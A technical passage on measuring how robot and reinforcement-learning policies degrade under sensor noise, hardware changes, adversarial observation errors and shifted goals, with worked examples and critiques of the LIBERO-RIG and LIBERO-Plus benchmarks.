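With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If δ is 0.01, the worst-case change moves 1% of the probability at each step from a state worth 100 to a state worth nothing. This lowers the value by 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 per step. The discounted loss over all steps is 100 times that, so the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. The lemma therefore allows almost any drop in value, even for this small change.

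Lobel and Parr show that this calculation counts some losses twice, because a robot that has already fallen down the stairs cannot fall again. Their own bound is

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

| δ | Original bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

At δ = 0.1, the original bound is nearly ten times the highest possible value. No general bound can be lower than the new one, because the following example reaches it. In one environment, a robot earns 1 point at every step forever. In the other, at each step it falls down the stairs with probability δ and earns nothing afterwards.

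The lemma still allows a loss of nearly half the value at δ = 0.01, so it is of little use for predicting a degradation curve, but it can help find errors. If a tester intended a change of 0.001 and the discounted value falls by 30, the simulator has probably changed by more than that.

### Policies that magnify small changes

The lemma leaves open whether trained policies actually respond so strongly. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this in simulated tasks without any randomness. They started two episodes in almost the same state and measured how quickly the episodes diverged. If the distance grows roughly as

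d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

then λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent (here λ is not a mixing weight). A positive exponent means that small differences grow, until the limits of the robot's movement stop them.

They trained policies with three algorithms for seven tasks. On the four walking and running tasks, all three had positive exponents. On the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative ones, so their episodes converged again, while Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment, still had positive exponents. For Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk, the exponent was 0.161 per step. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 57 steps.

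Such divergence can be harmless if the robot walks equally well on both paths, but it sometimes affected the return. Young and Pugeault gave a SAC walker a single initial push, always in the same direction, and varied its size. As the size changed, the total reward rose and fell repeatedly, and it was sometimes very low even though the average was good. Many episodes of such a policy will resemble episode C and have no single threshold.

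However, a high exponent doesn't reliably predict a steep degradation curve. Young and Pugeault also trained Dreamer V3 to keep its predicted paths close together, then tested it with increasing observation noise. The training improved its performance under noise on four of six tasks. The exponent fell the most on Walker Stand, from 0.169 to 0.065, but performance under noise stayed about the same. On Cartpole Swingup, performance under noise improved even though the exponent rose slightly.

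*GIFT*, the successor study by Young and Pugeault (2026), attributes the divergence partly to rewards that leave some of the robot's movements unconstrained. The reward for Humanoid Walk, for example, depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed. To reduce the divergence, they train a finished policy further, rewarding it for staying close to its own best episode. For SAC on that task, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003 and the average return rose slightly, from 920 to 940. For PPO the effect was much smaller, and on Walker Walk the exponent rose. The study reports no tests at increasing noise levels, so it is unclear how the extra training affects a degradation curve.

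In theory, such sensitivity can also make the value jagged. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that in continuous problems without a time limit, the value may have no well-defined slope when the exponent exceeds −ln γ. For a discount of 0.99, that threshold is about 0.01, well below the exponents of the walking policies. Their result concerns changes to the starting state and the policy, and doesn't apply to the finite mixtures above. Averaging over many starts may also smooth out the jaggedness.

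### From a drop to its cause

A tester who wants to explain a drop between two levels can proceed in five steps:

1. Bisect the interval between the levels.
2. Replay episodes that succeed at the lower strength and fail at the higher one.
3. Find the first action that differs.
4. Classify the failures by type.
5. Restore the components of the perturbation one at a time.

**Bisection** means testing the midpoint between a strength where the episode succeeds and one where it fails, then repeating this in the half where the outcome changes. Episode A succeeds at 8.5 centimetres and fails at 12, so the tester tries 10.25. After seven halvings, the interval is 0.3 millimetres wide. With the random numbers aligned, the two runs differ only in noise strength, so the tester can say that the extra noise caused this episode to fail. Bisection may miss other strengths where the outcome changes.

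Repeatedly halving the interval where the average curve drops helps to tell a slope from a jump. A jump stays entirely within one half each time, while a slope eventually splits between the two, though this can take several rounds. In the example with the stairs, the success rate falls by 100 points between λ = 0 and 0.01. Over four successive halvings, the lower half contains 99, 92, 71 and then 46 points of that drop. Because the halving has to stop at some point, the test can only show that any jump lies within an interval of a certain width.

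Replay works best on episodes whose outcome changes between perturbation strengths. In the earlier example with shared seeds, 13 episodes succeeded only at 6 centimetres and 3 only at 8.5. The tester should record the states, observations and actions of those 13 episodes at both strengths. The other 3 suggest that some outcomes may change with almost any disturbance.

The first action that differs between a successful run and a failed one is often not the cause of the failure. With noisy readings and continuous wheel speeds, the actions usually differ slightly from the first step onward, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts. Even a large one may be harmless. Suppose the robot first turns differently at step 212 and gets stuck between chair legs at step 340. The tester returns to step 212, substitutes the action from the successful run and lets the policy continue with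 the same noise. If the robot still gets stuck, correcting that action was not enough to prevent the failure. The tester can then rerun the episode several times, switching to clean readings at a later step each time. If switching at step 300 prevents the failure but switching at step 330 does not, the robot became unable to recover between those steps. Restarting an episode partway through requires restoring the policy's memory as well as the simulator's state.

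Substituting an action or cleaning a reading supports a causal claim because the tester changes one thing and keeps the other random inputs fixed. Comparing recordings without changing anything only suggests a cause. But if a policy magnifies small changes, any interference might save an episode, even if it doesn't correct the cause of the failure. For example, cleaning the readings near furniture might save 14 of 18 failed episodes. If equally large changes to the readings in open space save 12, being near furniture has little to do with the failures. If they save only 2, the case that bad readings near furniture cause the failures is much stronger.

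**Classifying the failures** shows which kind accounts for the drop:

| Noise | Success | Collisions | Stuck | Floor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 cm | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 cm | 55 | 17 | 23 | 5 |

Collisions are the most common failure at 8.5 centimetres, but 18 of the 20 additional failures at 12 centimetres come from the robot getting stuck. The tester should define the failure types before looking at the episodes and count each failure under the first event that made success impossible. A robot that gets stuck early can't collide later, so more failures of one type can mean fewer of another. The counts don't establish why the failures happen, but they help the tester decide what to restore first.

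**Restoring components** is necessary when a level changes several things at once. Suppose a level combines sensor noise with a thicker carpet:

| | Training carpet | Thicker carpet |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor noise | 90% | 70% |
| Sensor noise | 55% | 40% |

Removing the noise from the combined level raises success by 30 points, and restoring the original carpet raises it by 15. Doing both raises it by 50, which is 5 more than the sum of the separate gains. Adding the noise to the training environment lowers success by 35 points, so the effect of the noise is 30 points on the thick carpet and 35 on the original one. Measuring this difference requires testing all four combinations of noise and carpet. The same method works within a single component, for example by removing the noise only from the readings on the robot's left side.

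These tests establish causes only in the simulator, where the tester knows what has changed and can undo it. If the robot fails in a customer's home, it may be unclear whether the carpet, the sensor or something else is responsible. According to Wibowo and colleagues, identifying the changed component from recorded behaviour alone is an open problem. But the manufacturer can check a cause found in the simulator, for example by replacing the sensor and running the robot again in the same room.

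## Failures that the curve does not show

Bisection and replay explain a drop the tester has already seen. Some failures cause no visible drop because they are too rare to occur during the test or happen only under a change the tester never tried.

### Rare failures

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode. The chance that n independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5% is

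p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 500 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 robots that each clean once a day would have about 600 failures a day. If the tester divides the 500 episodes equally among five perturbation strengths, the 100 episodes at each strength rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles. The company would have to drive its car at least 100 million miles to show that it is worth selling. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident, by the formula above.

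The same problem occurred in a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 500 episodes would have had less than a 0.5% chance of including a fall.

To find such failures faster, they used the agent's own training history:

1. Record the starting condition of each training episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
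2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a starting condition.
3. Draw many new starting conditions and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat the third step until the agent fails.

Early versions of the agent fail often, so the network has many failures to learn from. In the median case, this search found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the search took 5 episodes and random testing took 1,000.

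The search shows that a policy can fail, but not how often. To estimate the rate, the tester must correct for how the starting conditions were chosen, using a method called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of homes have a staircase near the dock. The vacuum cleaner falls down it in 1% of runs there and never fails elsewhere, so its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. The tester runs half of all episodes in homes with a staircase, which is 50 times their real share, and counts each fall as 1/50 of a failure. Falls now occur once in 200 episodes on average, so the estimate is 1/200 × 1/50, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

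Uesato and colleagues' version of this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, while random testing needed 510,000.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. If it has developed a new weakness, the network may rate the dangerous conditions as safe. The tester will then seldom try them, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if those tests produce at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

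Failures under large perturbations can also help the tester find failures under smaller ones. If the vacuum cleaner often gets stuck with 12 centimetres of sensor noise, the tester can train a predictor on those episodes and use it to choose rooms for the test at 3 centimetres. But episodes in which furniture traps the robot under heavy noise won't help the tester find a staircase that is dangerous without any noise.

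### Perturbations chosen to do harm

A degradation curve under random noise shows the average effect of errors of a given size. The return can be far lower under the most harmful errors of that size, which a worst-case curve measures. Suppose a robot turns left when a weighted sum of its 100 sensor readings exceeds a limit. An error in a random direction typically moves this sum only a tenth (1/√100) as much as an error of the same size in the worst direction.

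The curves for Gaussian noise and for attacks are comparable only if both use the same measure of size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 100 readings has a total length of about 0.1 × √100 = 1. An attack with a total length of 0.1 is ten times smaller, although a paper might label both "0.1".

Gu and colleagues disturbed the four-legged robot's observations by between 0.2 and 0.8, using either uniform random noise or values chosen by the language model, which received the robot's state and reward. PPO lost more return with the language model's values. However, the two disturbances may not have been equally strong, because the paper's sample code gives the range only in the prompt and doesn't check that the answer stays within it. The random noise was also unusual, because it raised every reading by 0.5 on average.

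An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case performance. If the strongest attack the tester finds lowers the return from 1,000 to 700, the worst case is 700 or less, apart from sampling error. A stronger attack might lower it to 300. Trying several kinds of attack and keeping the lowest return tightens the bound, but can't rule out a stronger attack.

Certified methods provide a lower bound. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method for policies that estimate the value of each available action and choose the one with the highest estimate. The attacker may change the observation at every step by up to ε in Euclidean distance.

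The method first smooths the policy. At every step, the program makes many copies of the observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the estimated values of each action. The smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average. These averages change only gradually as the observation changes, so a small attack cannot alter the choice. The action stays the same under any error no longer than

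r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, the safe distance r is 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.042.

More smoothing can reduce the safe distance by bringing the two averages closer together. If doubling σ to 0.2 changed them to 0.65 and 0.55, r would fall to 0.026.

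Wu and colleagues also derive bounds on the return. The simplest treats all the errors in an episode of H steps as a single vector, whose length is at most ε√H. The expected return of the smoothed policy can then fall by at most

ε √H × √(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) / σ

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. For an episode of 200 steps with returns between 0 and 200 and σ = 0.1, an attack of size 0.001 can cost at most 23 points. At 0.01 the formula gives 226 points, more than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be loose and derive tighter ones, including one based on percentiles of the return.

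The experiments covered nine training algorithms on two Atari games, a highway simulation and CartPole. In Pong, the safe distance rose and fell periodically, so small errors were more dangerous at some moments than at others. The true worst-case return lies between the certified bound and the return under actual attacks. These two were often close, and in those cases the worst case is known fairly precisely.

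These guarantees apply to the smoothed policy, so a tester who plots its certified curve next to an attack curve for the original is comparing two different policies. The guarantees also cover only errors in the observations, so they don't limit the effect of a thicker carpet. Because the program estimates the averages by sampling, each guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

Even an exact worst-case curve doesn't show whether the policy is failing or the task has become impossible. Schott and colleagues address this problem with reward-preserving attacks.

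### Other axes and combinations

A policy can do well under one kind of perturbation and badly under another. The HalfCheetah policy lost far more of its return to observation noise than to action noise. Between noise levels of 0.10 and 0.15, however, the loss from action noise grew by 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for observation noise. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* also found that policies coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics. In that study, methods designed for robustness did about as well as leading methods that were not.

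The ranking of methods can change too. Wibowo and colleagues compiled results from RL-ViGen for policies that control a simulated robot hand using camera images. These are the success rates of three methods in training and under the harder version of each change:

| Method | Training | New colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
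| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1.2% | 22% |

VRL3 has the highest training score but fails almost completely when the colours change. PIE-G performs best with new colours, but SGQN succeeds three times as often as PIE-G when the camera moves. The training scores are again approximate readings from learning curves, but the other scores come directly from the benchmark.

Results can differ even between changes of the same type. In a driving simulator, the method SVEA had a return of 98 in mildly altered weather but 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts. Another method, DrQ, had returns of 32 and 16. Wibowo and colleagues classify both changes as shifts in the initial state, so a method could score well on "robustness to initial states" and still fail almost completely on new roads.

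Perturbations can also interact. Let J(σ, τ) be the success rate when one perturbation has strength σ and another has strength τ. The interaction is

I = J(σ, τ) − J(σ, 0) − J(0, τ) + J(0, 0)

The interaction is zero if the two losses add up. Sensor noise and thick carpet came close to this in the earlier example, with an interaction of 5 points. But suppose the vacuum cleaner normally succeeds in 90% of episodes. With a noisy distance sensor it succeeds in 85%, because it can still use its bump switch. With a broken bump switch it succeeds in 88%, because it can still use its distance sensor. With both faults it succeeds in only 20%. Adding the separate losses would predict 83%, so the interaction is −63 points, and neither single-axis curve shows it.

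Published tests that combine several changes often can't show whether the changes interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In robot-arm tasks from RL-ViGen, the easy condition alters the background, the medium one adds moving lights and a new arm colour, and the hard one adds a video background. Across these conditions, the method PIE-G had returns of 305, 175 and 142, and the method SRM had returns of 275, 156 and 64. From medium to hard, SRM's return fell by 92 and PIE-G's by 33. The experimenters would also have needed to test the video alone to find out whether SRM's larger drop came from the video itself or from its combination with the other changes.

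Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five axes with eight levels each give 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. A smaller test uses one realistic strength for each axis and covers every pair of axes. With five axes, this takes 16 conditions (ten pairs, five single changes and the training environment), or 1,600 episodes at 100 per condition. If success rates are near 80%, each interaction estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect severe interactions but not mild ones, and testing only pairs will miss failures that occur only when three changes are combined.

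The tester should start with faults that are likely to occur together. If two faults each affect 5% of robots independently, only one robot in 400 has both. If aging causes both faults, nearly all the affected robots may have both, and the combined test matters more than either fault's curve.

### A wrong goal pursued competently

In some failures the policy remains skilful but does the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end.

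In training, running to the right and looking for the coin earn the same reward. Adding noise to the image need not separate them either. Suppose one policy seeks the coin and another runs to the right, and noise makes obstacles equally hard for both to see:

| Test | Policy that seeks the coin | Policy that runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 95% | 95% |
| Training levels with image noise | 60% | 60% |
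| Moved coin, no noise | 95% | 50% |

The two degradation curves along the noise axis could be identical. The policies differ only when the coin is moved, and even then the second policy sometimes succeeds because it runs into the coin on its way. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the ordinary way collected the coin in 59% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A tester who saw only this figure might conclude that the agent was looking for the coin but had trouble reaching it.

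Langosco and colleagues counted two failures separately: the agent dies or gets stuck, or it reaches the end of the level but misses the coin. They also calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. The agent trained with the coin always at the end hit it slightly more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

They then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels. Moving the coin in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the second kind of failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

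A little variety in training is not always enough to stop agents from relying on a goal's usual location. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept relying on the location until the area was quite large.

These results suggest choosing axes differently, by listing everything that accompanies the reward in training, such as the coin's position, its colour or the wall next to it, and changing each one separately. To find out whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

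Some of these axes can be graded, such as the coin's distance from the end of the level. The share of test levels with a moved coin is less useful. Each episode either has a moved coin or doesn't, so average performance plotted against the share is just a straight line. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. A test could vary this ratio in steps.

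Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish misdirected skill from incompetence. It compares how well the agent's path fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits one following a fixed set of reactions to what it sees. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy that went to the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Counting where episodes end is cruder but takes almost no extra work.

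### Predicting performance in real use

The axes that a tester can build in a simulator may not be the ones that matter in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

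Robustness to one synthetic change may not even carry over to another. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, the 2021 study that added checkerboards and sine waves to the image tests, found that training on altered images helped most against corruptions that resembled the alterations. Several training methods that did well on ImageNet-C did much worse on corruptions that looked different from those in ImageNet-C.

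Neither result shows how well a simulated curve predicts how a real robot will perform, but the same problems can arise with robots. A simulated distance sensor may have independent random errors, while a real one misreads every glass door in the same way. Homes with noisy sensors may also have more dust, thicker carpets or older robots.

The manufacturer can check the prediction against real runs. Suppose the vacuum cleaner succeeds in 80 of 100 simulated episodes at 6 centimetres of noise, but in only 33 of 60 real runs (55%) with the same measured noise. The difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the real errors differ in form from the simulated ones or something else is wrong in those homes. The manufacturer can then test possible causes with the replay and substitution methods described earlier.

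Running several policies in the same homes is also useful, because a simulator that overestimates every policy's success rate may still rank them correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between policies, but deciding whether any is good enough to sell requires an accurate success rate.

### Beyond the last level

A curve has no measurements beyond the highest strength tested, and extrapolations that fit the same measured points can diverge quickly. For HalfCheetah with action noise, the returns were 3,790 at 0.10 and 3,072 at 0.15. Extending a straight line through these points gives a return of about 60 at 0.36, while extending an exponential curve, which falls by 19% for every additional 0.05 of noise, gives about 1,270.

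The exponential also gives 5,768 at zero noise, close to the measured 5,751, so it fits all three points well. But it could still be wrong at 0.36, because stronger noise might start to flip the robot onto its back, which may never have happened at 0.15. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner that easily crosses door sills of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres may be unable to cross one of 16.

A worst-case curve never rises as the perturbation gets stronger, so the worst-case return beyond the last level tested can't be higher than at that level, though it could be much lower. Average returns could be higher or lower beyond that level.

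If stronger perturbations may occur in use, the tester should add levels that cover them. Where this isn't possible, the manufacturer can restrict the robot to the tested range, for example by programming it to estimate its own sensor noise and stop when the estimate exceeds 24 centimetres. The estimate needs its own test, since a broken sensor that always reports the same distance would appear to have no noise.

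## Checking published tests of robots and language-model agents

Anyone judging a published graded test can ask what the strength number measures, how the designers chose the levels, how many episodes they ran, whether there is a reference curve, and what they can conclude from the results. The answers vary widely, even among tests that use the same simulated tasks.

Many tests of robot policies build on LIBERO, a collection of 40 tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects, for example by putting a bowl on a plate. Its four suites of ten tasks are Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks. The policies are vision-language-action models, networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. The best open models succeed in 93% to 98% of ordinary episodes, so this score barely distinguishes them.

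### Changing the robot's hardware

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's hardware and set-up. Its eleven axes include the position of the camera that films the scene, the calibration between camera and arm, how often the controller issues commands, and table height. Each axis has five levels in physical units. For calibration error, the arm carries out every command in a coordinate frame rotated by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 25 degrees.

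Each model runs 500 episodes for every combination of suite, axis and level, made up of ten tasks with 50 fixed starting states each. Files written in advance fix the perturbation for every episode, so all models face the same ones. Eight models completed all four suites, with these average success rates:

| Level | Success rate | Ratio to unperturbed rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.932 | |
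| 1 | 0.914 | 0.981 (0.978 to 0.984) |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.907 (0.896 to 0.916) |
| 3 | 0.767 | 0.823 (0.808 to 0.836) |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0.635 (0.614 to 0.654) |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.546 (0.523 to 0.568) |

Cui and colleagues made the first levels small so that each scale would start before performance dropped. They call the mildest settings "everyday drift" in their introduction, but the appendix makes clear that nobody measured these amounts on real robots. The results therefore show how models respond to errors of 2 or 5 degrees, but not how often robots in use have errors that large.

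Cui and colleagues use a non-inferiority test to find out which levels are nearly harmless. An ordinary significance test can't answer this, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. They set a margin of 5% and require the whole confidence interval of the ratio to lie above 0.95. Level 1 passes. Level 2 fails, and would also fail with a margin of 8%, because the upper end of its interval is 0.916.

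The intervals come from a bootstrap that draws whole tasks, each with its 50 episodes, because episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. At level 3, treating all 168,000 episodes as independent gives an interval of 0.765 to 0.769 for the success rate. Drawing whole tasks gives 0.742 to 0.789, about twelve times wider. The ratios have narrower intervals because the same tasks appear in both success rates, so differences in task difficulty partly cancel. With only ten tasks per suite, Cui and colleagues can't be sure that their intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

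### What the average over models and axes hides

The result that passed the test at level 1 was only an average over eight models and eleven axes. When the camera moved by 5 degrees of arc, the mildest change on that axis, the success rate of the model X-VLA on the Object suite fell from 97.8% to 37.6%, and that of NORA fell from 91.8% to 35.0%. A manufacturer using either model would be wrong to treat level 1 as safe.

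The shape of the average curve is also partly an artefact of the control-rate axis, whose levels aren't in order of strength. The average falls 18 points from level 3 to level 4 but only 8 from level 4 to level 5. The models trained at 20 commands per second, and levels 1 to 5 use 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100. Five commands per second is by far the most harmful of these, with a success rate of 0.153 at level 4, compared with about 0.59 at level 5. The average of the other ten axes falls from about 0.77 at level 3 to 0.64 and then to 0.50, so the last two drops are nearly equal.

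Cui and colleagues traced much of the collapse at five commands per second to models acting for longer without new images. The model OpenVLA-OFT plans eight movements at a time and carries them all out before it uses another image. At the slower rate, each movement lasts four times as long. The model's success fell to 10% of its unperturbed rate. Giving it four times as much simulated time per episode raised this only to 21%, while letting it replan every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80%. Extra time helped another model, π0.5, much more, raising its success from 50% to 80% of its unperturbed rate, and more frequent replanning brought it to 89%.

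The levels also don't support ranking the axes, although *LIBERO-RIG* concludes that camera placement is the most damaging change. The axis with the lowest success rate is camera position at level 3, control rate at level 4 and calibration error at level 5. Cui and colleagues caution that level numbers on different axes are not on a common scale.

A test's score also depends on which axes it includes. A pilot version included delays between a command and its execution, and a delay of 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left this axis out of the score because software around the model can solve the problem by waiting for the arm to stop before planning again. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a buyer whose robot lacks such software still needs the result.

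### Whether the perturbed tasks were still possible

Cui and colleagues tested whether a controller that knows the calibration error can still do the tasks. They replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied to each command. At 10 and 25 degrees, these replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as ordinary replays, which shows that it can. The figure can exceed 100% because each suite had only 20 replays, so a single replay changes the success rate by 5 points.

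On three other axes, Cui and colleagues used a scripted controller that follows the path of a demonstration and corrects itself at every step. With it, they could not confirm that 30 of the conditions, or directions of change within them, were solvable. On 29 of those 30, at least one tested model reached 30% or more of its own unperturbed success rate, and on 17 of them a model succeeded in more than 85% of episodes. They had planned to exclude whatever the controller couldn't solve, but this raised the scores, particularly those of the less robust models, so they now count every episode.

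Such checks show that success is possible, but not how often a good policy would succeed. The other models' results can serve as a reference curve for that. On LIBERO-10 with 25 degrees of calibration error, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 10.0% of episodes and X-VLA in 96.4%, so nearly all of OpenVLA-OFT's loss was avoidable. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, while most of the others output a movement relative to the hand's current position. An absolute target may let the arm correct its error at the next step, but the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the type of output caused the difference.

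In about 5% of the episodes on the camera axes, an object needed for the task never came into the moved camera's view. The models that also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist might still find it, but NORA has no wrist camera.

### Levels set by the models' own results

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, perturb LIBERO in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. The benchmark has 10,030 perturbed tasks in five difficulty levels. Fei and colleagues ran four models on each task and counted how many succeeded:

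| Level | Models that solved the task | Average success of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The right-hand column follows from the definition, so the average curve of these four models would fall from 100% to 0% whatever the perturbations were. The plot captions still describe the levels as increasing "intensity". This circular calibration makes levels based on failures hard to interpret.

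Levels made this way may not differ in difficulty. Suppose each of the four models has a 50% chance of solving every task. By chance, all four would solve about one task in sixteen and all four would fail about one in sixteen, with the rest in between. Equally hard tasks would fill all five levels, and a fifth model with the same ability would score about 50% at each. If its curve falls instead, some tasks are harder for all of the models, but the curve doesn't show what makes them harder.

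In the version of *LIBERO-Plus* presented at a computer vision conference, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests for not revealing when and how models fail. The supplement keeps the same definition of the levels, so they can't show at what perturbation strength a model fails either. The physical settings could show this. For example, the camera moves by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance. Anyone with the results for each task could group them by angle or distance and draw a degradation curve.

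Fei and colleagues also removed tasks that all or most of the models solved, which reduced the original 14,000 to 10,030. This avoids a ceiling effect, but success on the remaining tasks no longer estimates how often a model fails after a typical change of camera. Their results from before this filtering are more useful for that purpose:

| Model | Original tasks | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting position | Object layout |
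|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |

These losses are far too large to be chance, since each perturbation type had 2,000 candidate tasks. They show that the models depend heavily on the usual camera and starting position. But each percentage averages over weak and strong changes, so it can't be used to find a threshold.

Fei and colleagues also combined perturbations in pairs and found that OpenVLA-OFT did worse than they expected for every pair. They assumed that losses multiply. If a model succeeds 97% of the time normally, 60% with one change and 80% with another, the expected rate with both is 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.97 = 49%. Adding the losses, as in the interaction formula given earlier, predicts 43%. A measured rate of 46% would be worse than expected if losses multiply but better than expected if they add, so the sign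 of an interaction is hard to interpret unless the paper states the formula.

Finally, they trained OpenVLA-OFT further on perturbed tasks. On their own benchmark, its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the camera angles in the extra training differed from those in the test by 5 degrees, so the test conditions were not very new to it. On LIBERO-RIG, an independent benchmark, the same model gained 20 points for camera position, 17 for camera orientation and 5 for field of view. The two benchmarks use different ranges, so the smaller gains may have several causes. On every other axis, including faults such as calibration error that don't show up in camera images, training on altered images changed success by at most 2 points.

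### Flat curves from ignored inputs

In LIBERO-RIG, errors of up to 5 centimetres in the arm's reported position barely changed average success, which was 0.931 at level 3 and 0.932 without noise. Two of the eight models, NORA and MolmoAct, never receive the reported position, so the perturbation couldn't have affected them. Most of the others barely respond to it, probably because the images also show the arm. X-VLA, which does use it, lost 20 points at the highest level.

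The noise affected only the arm position reported to the model, while the motors' own controller still had the correct position. When Cui and colleagues put the same noise into the controller, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47% of episodes at 2 centimetres, compared with 96% when the noise was only in the report. A real sensor fault could affect both, so the results with noise only in the report do not show that these robots tolerate faulty position sensors.

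Fei and colleagues found something similar with language. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 points, a smaller drop than most models had. Removing the instructions hardly changed its success on the Object suite. But when they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the model usually carried out the old task. A small drop under rewording can therefore mean that the model isn't using the instruction.

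Both cases suggest checking any flat curve by replacing the input with something useless. If the score stays the same, the curve doesn't show how well the policy copes with errors in that input.

### Moving the objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results. The success rates of π0 and OpenVLA, an older relative of OpenVLA-OFT, fell to zero when the objects' starting positions changed, while π0.5 still reached 38% on the Goal suite. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 had succeeded on 70.4% of tasks with altered layouts. The two results for π0 are compatible, because some layout changes in LIBERO-Plus add objects but leave the target where it was, and the distances may also differ. Neither figure alone is enough to judge whether π0 is robust to changes in layout.

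Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond about 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Distance is a true strength axis because its levels don't depend on the models' results. But the discussion doesn't convert the units into centimetres, so a reader can't compare the threshold with the size of an object or the width of the gripper. The 50 episodes per task are enough to detect a fall in success rate from over 90% to zero.

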